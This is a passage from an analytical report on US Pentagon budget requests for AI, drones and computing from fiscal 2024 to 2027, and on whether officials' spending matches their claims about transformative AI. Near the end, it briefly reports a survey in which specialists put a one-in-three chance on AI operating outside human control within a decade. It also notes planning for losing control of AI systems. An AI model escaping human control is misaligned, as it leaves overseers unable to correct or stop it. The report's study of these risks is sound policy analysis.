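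Growth in the overall budget explains little of the increase in these requests. At their fiscal 2025 share, AI and CJADC2 would have received about $5.5 billion of the $1,450 billion, but the request was $58.5 billion. Autonomous systems would have received about $20 billion at their fiscal 2026 share, but the request was $54.0 billion.

A larger budget matters more because it removes the need to choose between priorities. Hurst told reporters that this budget did not have the usual tension between modernizing the force and keeping it ready. The Pentagon could ask for AI data centers as well as raises, ships and new barracks. An official whose opinion of AI had not changed since the capped request for fiscal 2025 could now ask for billions more without competing against other priorities, so some of the increase probably reflects looser spending limits rather than stronger beliefs about AI.

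The third possibility is that officials were asking for money they might never get because asking risked little. Breaking Defense called the DAWG request a gamble, since elections were due in November 2026 and another reconciliation bill looked unlikely. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defense appropriations, told Air Force officials that he would put priority needs in the regular budget or a supplemental request, according to the Congressional Research Service. When a reporter asked whether the discretionary money alone would be enough, Hurst replied that the Pentagon wouldn't ask for the rest if it didn't want it, and that officials would work out a new strategy if reconciliation proved to be the wrong way to get it.

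Officials had reason to think Congress might fund the request through reconciliation, because in 2025 it had provided even more that way than the fiscal 2026 request had counted on. If they gave the new request a one-in-four chance, to use an invented figure, the expected value of its computing portion would still have been $11.5 billion, over six times the whole AI request for fiscal 2025. But they gave up almost nothing by asking, because the computing plan did not displace any other program. An official who thought AI would probably be useful could therefore have signed the same request as one who thought it would transform the world.

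The low-cost bid probably best explains the size of the request, while changed expectations better explain why officials chose computing and drones. Hurst's prepared remarks at the April briefing suggest that AI was not the leading priority. He mentioned "AI and data infrastructure" once, in a list of presidential priorities, without giving an amount, though he and Whitney gave figures for ships, satellites, missiles and pay raises.

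The $12.5 billion for AI and CJADC2 outside the computing plan received much less attention than the plan did, but it is better evidence of what officials were willing to pay for. If the only mandatory money in it is the $2.9 billion for AI-enabled deterrence and Alpha-1, officials put at least $9.6 billion into the regular discretionary budget, where AI still had to compete with other programs. That is three times the fiscal 2025 amount, while the total discretionary request grew by 29 percent. Broader counting may account for part of the rise. The rest would mean that officials gave AI a higher priority, but they could have requested this much because they expected AI to be useful across the military, without expecting it to be transformative.

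## What Congress provided

The Pentagon ended up with somewhat more than it requested on the few AI budget lines that outsiders can trace through fiscal 2024 and 2025. As of 7 December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the much larger fiscal 2027 request, which included $46.0 billion for government-owned AI computing.

Enacted amounts are mainly evidence of what lawmakers expect from AI. Pentagon leaders may hold the same expectations after a committee cuts their request. But when money is short, officials have to choose which parts of a request to defend, and those choices are better evidence of their priorities than the request itself.

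### Small additions in fiscal 2024 and 2025

In 2023 the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $281 million more for AI than the Pentagon had requested for fiscal 2024, according to Shephard Media's *US to increase funds for artificial intelligence capabilities in FY2024*. That would have raised the $1.8 billion request by about 16 percent. Senator Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat, called fielding AI and other new capabilities "absolutely, unequivocally key".

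No single figure shows how much of the $281 million Congress provided, but the Pentagon's lists of research programs give a partial answer. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Research elements | Requested | Final or enacted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO, fiscal 2024 | 666.8 | 811.1 | +22 percent |
| Army AI research, fiscal 2024 | 48.0 | 57.8 | +20 percent |
| CDAO, fiscal 2025 | 657.3 | 746.9 | +14 percent |
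| Army AI research, fiscal 2025 | 48.9 | 60.9 | +25 percent |

Together the CDAO and Army elements gained about $154 million in fiscal 2024, a little more than half of what the Senate committee wanted to add for AI across the department. Officials may have moved some of that money from other programs after Congress acted, so Congress may have provided only part of the gain.

Fiscal 2025 was the first year that the military spent entirely under a continuing resolution, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. These stopgap laws generally forbid new programs, but the AI elements again ended up above their requests. The Pentagon also signed its four agreements with frontier AI companies that summer, using fiscal 2025 research money for at least three of them. Officials may have treated the agreements as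 part of existing programs or used an exception, and the agreements needed little money at signing. A stopgap would have been a much bigger obstacle to something like a new data center.

These additions are weak evidence that lawmakers were slightly more enthusiastic about AI than the Pentagon was, at least while AI cost little. All $12 million added to the Army elements in fiscal 2025 went to the one closest to producing a prototype, and a senator who wanted work for a home-state company might have made the same change.

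### The 2025 reconciliation law

For fiscal 2026 Congress provided the Pentagon with about $1.01 trillion in total, according to the Congressional Research Service, compared with a request of $961.6 billion. Most of the difference came from the reconciliation law of July 2025, Public Law 119-21. The Pentagon had counted on $113.3 billion from that law, but the law provided about $152 billion, according to Forecast International's *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 Spending Plans* (2026). The regular appropriation was roughly $10 billion above the discretionary request.

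It is unclear how much of this money was for AI, because the reconciliation law's sums don't match the Pentagon's program elements and Congress never voted on the $13.4 billion total for autonomous and remotely operated systems. The Pentagon reported putting most of the law's money into weapons programs in fiscal 2026. It also planned to spend $140.7 million of mandatory money on the CDAO's Alpha-1 element.

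Trimble reports in *Debrief* that the Pentagon also launched DAWG in late 2025. But the office's first budget was less than 2 percent of the $13.4 billion, so the services were probably still running most drone programs themselves.

The law is a poor independent check on the fiscal 2026 request. Lawmakers were already writing the bill when the Pentagon published its detailed request in June 2025, so the request may partly reflect what Republicans in Congress had agreed to provide.

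Almost a year after the law passed, officials had obligated only half of the money, a slower rate than for regular appropriations, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. This is only weak evidence that the programs weren't urgent, since the money is available for five years. The committee also objected that a stopgap law doesn't extend reconciliation money. An AI program that depends on it could therefore run out of money while programs in the regular budget continue.

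### How the $350 billion request stalled

Senior Republicans doubted the fiscal 2027 plan for mandatory funding from the start. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense appropriations subcommittee, said at a Senate hearing in June 2026 that another reconciliation bill was "really not an option" (Mesa 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, said the Pentagon was taking a "terrible risk".

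In July House Republicans proposed a smaller package with $60 billion for defense, about a sixth of the request. It would mostly have paid for items connected with the Iran war, especially replacement munitions, according to Forecast International. The House adopted the budget resolution, the first step toward passing such a package, by two votes. In August Senate Republicans put the matter off until the fall, according to Roll Call's *Republicans punt budget for reconciliation package into the fall* (2026). They didn't vote on a resolution before the midterm elections.

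The regular bills were also late. In September, the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had not passed the annual defense policy act. That month, the House passed a stopgap to fund the government until 11 December (Heckman, 2026, *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill*).

Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January 2027, which left Republicans a few weeks to pass a party-line bill. On 12 November Trump told Senate Republicans to move the $350 billion package immediately. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Hegseth called that amount the minimum the Pentagon needed. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, could lose only three Republican votes. Rand Paul had vowed to oppose the bill, Josh Hawley said he couldn't imagine why the Senate would pass it, and McConnell, Collins and Lisa Murkowski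 had expressed doubts in June.

On 18 November Thune said it was still an "open question" whether he had the votes, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" and that any bill would have to be smaller and cover the costs of operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026).

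By 7 December the package had not passed, and negotiators had no deal to keep the government open after 11 December (Cohen 2026, *BGOV Budget*). The mandatory request has little chance after the new Congress arrives. The Democrat expected to chair the House Armed Services Committee has talked of capping defense spending at $1 trillion (McDougall 2026, *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*). That is less than the Pentagon's discretionary request alone.

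The failure of the $350 billion request is weak evidence of what Congress expects from AI, because none of the objections Mesa reported were about AI. Republicans worried about the politics of another party-line bill and the risk of relying on one, while Democrats opposed the Iran war and the size of the defense increase.

### Drones and AI in the regular bills

Three of the four main defense committees had finished their regular bills by August. The table uses the Congressional Research Service's figures, in billions of dollars.

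| Item | Mandatory request | Discretionary request | House Armed Services | Senate Armed Services | House Appropriations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAWG | 53.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AI data centers and their first chips | 29.5 | None | None | None | None |
| Collaborative combat aircraft | None | 2.58 | 2.44 | 2.58 | 2.54 |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

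All three committees gave DAWG the full discretionary amount. They also nearly matched the request for the drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The House Appropriations Committee included another $1.4 billion for the task force that leads counter-drone work.

None of the committees funded the AI data centers, but the Pentagon had not requested any discretionary money for them, and these bills covered only the regular budget. The committees could still have added money. The Senate Armed Services Committee and House Appropriations Committee each added about $1.5 billion for the E-7, a radar plane that the Pentagon had left out of its request. Pentagon leaders had since signaled that they wanted to continue the program, according to *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (Insinna, 2026). Finding $29.5 billion for data centers within the same total would have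 been far harder, so the lack of funding is only slight evidence that lawmakers didn't want them.

The Senate Armed Services Committee expected autonomous weapons to matter enough to need their own headquarters. Its bill would create a combatant command for autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). It would also limit funds for DAWG and for Hegseth's travel until the Pentagon delivered reports required by earlier laws.

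*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field 2026) found a similar mix of support and distrust in both chambers' policy bills. Lawmakers back new technology but worry that the Pentagon hasn't used the flexibility they already gave it. They can therefore expect a lot from autonomous weapons and still refuse to give DAWG $54.6 billion at once.

### The Iran war and money for AI software

According to Lackey's *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (2026), in fiscal 2026 the Iran war drained the operation and maintenance accounts that pay for much of the Pentagon's AI software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and discloses that the company has a commercial interest in the funding the article recommends.

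In May 2026 Hurst, the acting comptroller, put the cost of operations in Iran at $29 billion, a figure the Pentagon acknowledged was incomplete. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, later estimated $34 billion to $42 billion. The head of the Navy said the service was already cutting exercises, flight hours and recruit training. Lackey argues that AI software now has to compete with those activities for money, and that the commands that most need fast decisions are often the least able to pay for the software.

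On 24 June the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in supplemental funding, including $67.1 billion for defense. Of the defense money, $17.3 billion was for operating costs and $21 billion for replacing munitions. None was specifically for AI software, even though Trump had issued two directives earlier that month calling for rapid AI adoption. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no further detail.

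The lack of money labeled for AI software in the supplemental is some evidence that officials didn't consider it urgent, because a supplemental is one of the fastest ways to request money and this one also covered priorities unrelated to the war. But Lackey acknowledges that supplementals rarely label money so narrowly. Commands could also have bought AI software with the money for operating costs, and part of the $5.1 billion might have gone to AI.

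Lackey's account of the squeeze is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The Navy cuts in the article are to training and flying, not software. AI software is also cheap compared with a war. The $200 million ceiling on Google's agreement is less than 1 percent of Hurst's $29 billion, so leaders who thought AI would soon be decisive could have protected its funding. A single command has less freedom to do that. If it drops a software subscription to pay for fuel, the choice reflects how much it needs the software this month and is very weak evidence of what its commander expects from AI in ten years.

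### What survived when money ran short

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its bill in November, when it was clear that the Pentagon would probably never get most of the $350 billion it had requested through reconciliation. The committee moved nearly $69 billion of this mandatory request, about a fifth, into the regular budget, according to its *Defense, 2027*. It kept the bill's total almost exactly equal to the discretionary request, so it had to free up money elsewhere in the bill. For example, it spread out payments for several large ships, partly to pay for munitions.

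| Item | Mandatory request | Amount moved into the regular budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear contracts for munitions | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93 percent |
| Golden Dome missile shield | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion | 54 percent |
| DAWG | $53.6 billion | $3.0 billion | 6 percent |

The committee also moved $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters and apparently $2 billion for defenses against drones. These five items total about $61 billion, which leaves about $8 billion. Even if all of that went to government-owned AI computing, the plan would get less than a fifth of its $46.0 billion. The committee's list of critical areas for extra money includes munitions, drones, missile defense and shipbuilding, but not AI.

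The 6 percent figure understates how well drones did. If the $3.0 billion comes on top of the $1.0 billion in the regular request, DAWG's programs would get about 18 times what the office had in fiscal 2026, although the committee wants to spread its drone money across the services. Senators who were cutting ship payments to save money still funded a very large increase in drones, which is fairly good evidence that they expect drones to matter in war.

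The bill is weaker evidence of what the senators expect from AI. The war had used up missiles, so they had an urgent reason to buy more regardless of what they thought about AI. The committee also wanted annual funding for things the military has to buy every year, while the Pentagon had presented its data centers as a large one-time purchase and justified them in a single paragraph. Some senators may have expected private companies to build enough computing capacity. Even so, a committee convinced that transformative AI was a few years away would probably have made computing a priority.

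The Pentagon's position in December is better evidence of what its leaders expect. At a defense forum in California on the first weekend of the month, Trump repeated his call for a $1.5 trillion budget, but officials discussed a smaller increase for munitions that Congress could attach to a stopgap funding bill. Hurst put the need at $45 billion, according to Cohen, almost the same as the price of the AI computing plan. Officials had been able to request both missiles and data centers in April without choosing between them, but in December, with much less money likely, they emphasized missiles.

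An official who expected transformative AI by 2030 would still want missiles in 2027, so this choice doesn't rule out high expectations. But such an official would also have tried to save part of the computing plan. Some may have done so in private, since, according to Rainey, Pentagon officials were working with congressional committees on a smaller budget in November.

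## Official statements set against the money

In January 2026, Hegseth promised an "AI first warfighting force", according to the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*. By December, when much less money looked likely, Pentagon officials were emphasizing munitions over AI data centers. Whether these spending priorities are inconsistent with official statements depends on how much officials had claimed for AI.

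The most modest claim is that AI is a useful tool that saves staff time or sorts data faster. Some officials say that AI will give one side a decisive advantage in war. The strongest claim is that AI will match or exceed human abilities in general. Buying drones and targeting software would make sense for an official who expects AI to give a decisive military advantage, but it would be an odd response for one who expects superhuman AI.

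### What officials said about each request

| Request | Statement | Level of claim | What the request funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | Hicks, March 2023: the Pentagon will buy "game changing capabilities" | No specific claim about AI | $170 billion for procurement, $1.8 billion for AI |
| Fiscal 2025 | Austin, spring 2024: cyber funding will help expand AI programs | Useful tool | $1.8 billion for AI again |
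| Fiscal 2026 | Michael, December 2025: the military should adopt commercial AI soon | Useful tool | $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems |
| Fiscal 2027 | Hegseth, January 2026: the military will be "AI first" | Decisive advantage | $46.0 billion for AI computing |
| Fiscal 2027 | Stanley, March 2026: generals all expect AI tools in the next war | Decisive advantage | More than $1.5 billion to expand Maven |

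Defense leaders hardly mentioned AI when they presented the fiscal 2024 request. Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, opened the overview book with a statement that mentioned hypersonic missiles, energy efficiency and commissary prices but not AI. Hicks, his deputy, called the request a "procurement budget" and said its purpose was to convince China's leaders every day that "today is not the day" for aggression. The Joint Base San Antonio article that quotes her covers fighters, submarines and missile defense without mentioning AI.

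Austin said slightly more a year later. The Department of Defense's written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee listed AI programs among the things that $14.5 billion for cyberspace would help pay for. Austin also wrote that "when we sharpen our tech edge, we expand our military edge", but he was referring to technology in general, including munitions and manufacturing.

In both years, officials made small claims for AI when they presented the budget, and they requested small amounts for it. A gap between statements and money appears only when the requests are compared with the Pentagon's strategies, which said that AI would transform the character of warfare. Officials write budget presentations to defend choices they have already made, so the presentations are likely to match the budget. Leaders' statements on other occasions are a better test.

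In December 2025, two months into fiscal 2026, research chief Emil Michael described a plan to supply commercial AI directly to users for office work and combat (Vincent, 2025). The headline money in the fiscal 2026 request was for drones rather than commercial models. Little can be inferred from this mismatch, since access to commercial models was cheap and Michael's plan came six months after the request.

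Hegseth's speech matches the next request much better. He promised to "invest heavily" in computing, from data centers to the front line, and three months later the Pentagon requested money for a plan that included large data centers and portable units. The services had drawn up their fiscal 2027 plans in 2025, so the speech probably announced a decision that officials had already made.

Cameron Stanley, whom Hegseth introduced in the speech as the new head of the CDAO, has made similar claims. In March 2026 Stanley said that every three- and four-star officer he had recently met expected the next war to be fought with AI tools, GovCon Wire reported. He later said that Maven had helped identify and coordinate attacks on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days (about 340 a day), according to GovCIO Media.

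Hegseth came closest of these officials to predicting transformative AI when he said that AI could "disrupt and transform every area of human endeavor". If he meant it literally, he was describing a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. But he was speaking at SpaceX, beside Elon Musk, whose AI company was about to supply Grok to the Pentagon, and praising AI there carried no risk for him. The rest of the speech was about data sharing, hiring and faster contracts, which an official would also want if AI were only a good military tool.

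Hegseth also said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system act as its developers intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was accepting a risk that worries many people who expect superhuman AI. However, he had just complained about slow committees, so he may have meant disagreement between offices. The remark is therefore poor evidence of what he thinks about advanced AI.

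### AGI in the budget books

The terms "artificial general intelligence", "AGI" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the opening pages of the Pentagon's overview books for fiscal 2024 through 2027. Officials use these pages to describe their strategy and begin listing their main investments. The terms may appear in later chapters, but if AGI had been an important reason for a request, officials would probably have mentioned it at the start.

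Official descriptions of AI changed over the four years. In the fiscal 2024 book, the Department of Defense named AI as one of five technologies that "can change traditional, kinetic military conflict", along with quantum science, autonomous weapons designs, biotechnology and space technologies. It repeated the sentence a year later, after the release of GPT-4. The list of innovation investments at the start of the fiscal 2026 book includes autonomous systems but not AI. For fiscal 2027, the Department of War put AI at the top of the equivalent list and said that the computing plan would build "an enduring strategic advantage". This language is about military advantage and does not suggest that AI might match human abilities in general.

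Searching for "transformative" gives misleading results. In the opening pages of the fiscal 2027 book, the word describes investments in critical minerals.

The absence of these terms is only moderate evidence that officials did not expect AGI. Officials who did expect it might have avoided the subject for fear of sounding eccentric or alerting China. That explanation is weaker for fiscal 2027, because by then Congress had put AGI into a defense law. Lawfare, a site about national security law, notes that the law does not define AGI.

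The same search will be almost useless for later requests because the government has changed its terminology. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence" on 29 September 2026. The government now uses the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence", though some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (Military AI, 2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed the CDAO in November and said its mission had not changed. The fiscal 2028 budget books may therefore use "super intelligence" hundreds of times to refer to chatbots or maintenance programs.

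### Money for preparations

Spending is harder to relabel than official statements. The cheap preparations that would suggest that officials expect transformative AI are testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights, and planning for losing control of an AI system or for a rival's breakthrough.

The Pentagon tests AI, but mainly to find out whether it works. The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires a team led by the CDAO to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The law ends the team by 2030, though officials worried about increasingly capable models would want a permanent one. In his January speech, Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that slow AI down, and he set up a group that can waive any requirement not set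 by law.

The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI is also understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the office had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. As a rough guess, all ten people would cost $3 million a year, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the vacancies. The Pentagon's civilian workforce cuts in 2025 could explain some of them, but leaders who thought the work was urgent could have made an exception for seven people.

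To protect model weights, Congress told the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on defending advanced AI from theft and sabotage by other countries, Lawfare reports. Guidance is useful but costs little, and companies must pay for most of the protection themselves. The agency's budget is secret, so it may be doing more than the law requires.

The same authorization act ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee of senior officials by April 2026 to plan for AGI, including by examining how people could override AI and what rivals are developing. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) mentions no funding for the committee, and an authorization act cannot provide any.

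A proposed amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would go further and create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the CDAO (House Rules Committee, 2026). Both ideas came through Congress, so they are better evidence that some lawmakers take AGI seriously than that Pentagon leaders do.

The public budget has no large, clearly labeled sum for any of the four preparations. But the agreements with frontier AI companies pay for some forecasting of future models, and staff can hold meetings and write plans without a budget line. The Pentagon may therefore be preparing more than the budget shows, but probably not on the scale one would expect if its leaders were sure that transformative AI was a few years away.

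### Insincere officials or a slow budget

One explanation for the gap is that officials do not believe their strongest claims about AI. If so, they would make those claims mostly in speeches and neglect even cheap preparations. The seven vacant positions and Hegseth's remark about every area of human endeavor both fit this explanation.

Peltier (2020), in *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is*, examined the fiscal 2021 request, which officials had called an "irreversible implementation" of a strategy that considered AI necessary for winning future wars. Peltier sorted 1,200 research programs by hand, then trained a machine-learning model on them to sort the other 10,000 or so. Funding for new technologies other than hypersonic weapons rose by only 1 percent, from $7.89 billion to $7.97 billion. Peltier concluded that the Pentagon was not making the sacrifices its strategy required, which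 falls short of accusing officials of insincerity.

AI was an exception in Peltier's data. Programs the model classified as AI grew 46 percent, from $1.36 billion to $1.98 billion. The Pentagon's own figure for fiscal 2021 was $841 million, so the model probably counted some programs that had little to do with AI. If much of the growth was real, officials were acting on at least part of what they said.

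The armed forces used Maven on thousands of targets in Iran, which also makes it hard to argue that Pentagon leaders are insincere about AI's military value. Insincerity could plausibly explain only their grandest claims.

An anonymous survey gives a better idea of what people in national security believe, because respondents gain nothing by exaggerating. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 practitioners that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran between April and July 2026. Of those who answered, 63 percent expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and the median respondent saw a 33 percent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Nearly half of the respondents work or have worked in the Defense Department (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least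 a 10% chance humans*).

These respondents are not typical officials, since more than 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey. Many respondents have left government, and the results do not show how many of the rest can influence a budget. The survey does show that specialists close to the Pentagon commonly expect AGI, even though Pentagon leaders do not mention it in their budget summaries.

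In the survey's foreword, Philip Reiner, the think tank's chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's first central AI office, blame institutions for failing to act on what their own experts already believe. If they are right, budget requests should reflect experts' beliefs a year or two after they form them. The fiscal 2027 request fits that prediction, as does McCord's description of the fiscal 2024 request as a budget of continuity with no new directions.

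Defense contractors also blame the process. In Defense One's *Defense Department budget request goes hard on AI, autonomy*, Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of the drone maker Shield AI, said the Pentagon should not commit to 17-to-20-year programs for technology that changes every two or three years. Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, another drone maker, wanted the Pentagon to return to the market regularly. Both companies have a financial interest in faster purchases, but GAO, which has no such interest, has also warned that the Pentagon's way of buying leads to late and expensive programs.

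Slow budgeting explains the lack of large new programs well, but not the lack of small ones. The Pentagon found $100 million for its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell without waiting for a new request, so it could have found a few million for testing AI for dangerous abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that survey respondents gave a different reason, a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials". If they are right, those officials may never have come to expect transformative AI, and a faster process would not have changed what they requested.

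The CDAO's loss of rank is ambiguous evidence. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary until 2025, when the Pentagon moved it under the research chief. Some analysts warned that this could bury its work, but Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, said the office could now move faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026).

If the process is the main obstacle, it will delay any response to AGI for some time yet. The steering committee's report is due on 31 January 2027, after the services have drawn up their fiscal 2028 plans. In a normal cycle, the first request the report could fully influence is the one for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028.

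### Private money and secret money

Officials who expect companies to pay for developing AI would probably spend money on using and securing commercial models but little on building their own. Hegseth supported this explanation when he told the SpaceX audience that the Pentagon would tap into "hundreds of billions of dollars in private capital". The small agreements with frontier AI companies and Michael's plan for commercial tools are also consistent with it.

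Peltier reported that some critics opposed more federal money for AI research because it might duplicate what companies were already doing. He disagreed, arguing that investors neglect research with little commercial value and that the military finds it hard to adapt commercial AI. He also cited a study in which public money for defense research led companies to spend more on their own research. He wrote before ChatGPT, when private investment in AI was far smaller, so the case for leaving model development to companies is stronger now.

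Private investment is the best explanation for why the Pentagon requested no money for its own frontier model in fiscal 2024 to 2026, but not for the missing preparations. It also explains only part of the fiscal 2027 request, in which the Pentagon asked for tens of billions of dollars to own computing capacity it could have rented.

Secrecy would explain the missing preparations better, since the government would have good reason to hide a plan for a Chinese breakthrough. Some AI spending is certainly classified, such as the "AI-enabled deterrence" in the fiscal 2027 request. But neither GAO nor the other analysts discussed here argue that secret money closes the gap. If secrecy were the main explanation, the Pentagon would probably also have hidden its largest AI project, a computing plan, but it published the plan's $46.0 billion price.

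The survey is also weak evidence against secret preparations. Respondents, who included people from the intelligence agencies, said that no institution had a way to act on a warning that AI was escaping control. A large secret program would need the cooperation of many offices, so some of these specialists would probably have heard of it, though a few might not have known or might have kept quiet.

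### The case that there is no gap

The opposing view is that officials have mostly requested money for what they talked about, since they promised faster decisions, better targeting and more drones, and their requests funded Maven, computing and drones. When a reporter asked about AI in the June 2025 briefing, a Navy official replied that it would appear "throughout many of our" weapon systems, according to the Department of Defense. An official who sees AI as a component of weapons would see no contradiction in a budget made up largely of weapons.

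Defense One's account of the fiscal 2026 request supports this view. It describes big investments in flying and underwater drones, data labeling, and tools for deploying AI models. In April 2026 Hurst said the drone money would go into existing technology, which is hard to reconcile with a bet on AI that does not exist yet.

This view fits the statements in the table better than any of the four explanations for a gap. None of those officials claimed that AGI was coming, so the lack of money for it does not contradict them. The view fits less well with the years before fiscal 2024, when the Pentagon's strategies described AI as essential to future wars but its AI total was about 0.1 percent of the budget. Hegseth's broadest remark is also an exception, but one sentence in a speech is weak evidence compared with four budget requests.

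In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, offers a way to reconcile these requests with the survey. He distinguishes a familiar race with China for economic and military supremacy from a race toward superintelligence, which he calls "alien to our strategic thinking". The Pentagon's leaders talk about the race with China and request money for it. Many specialists in the survey expect AGI by 2032, but their expectation has had little visible effect on the leaders' speeches or the budget.
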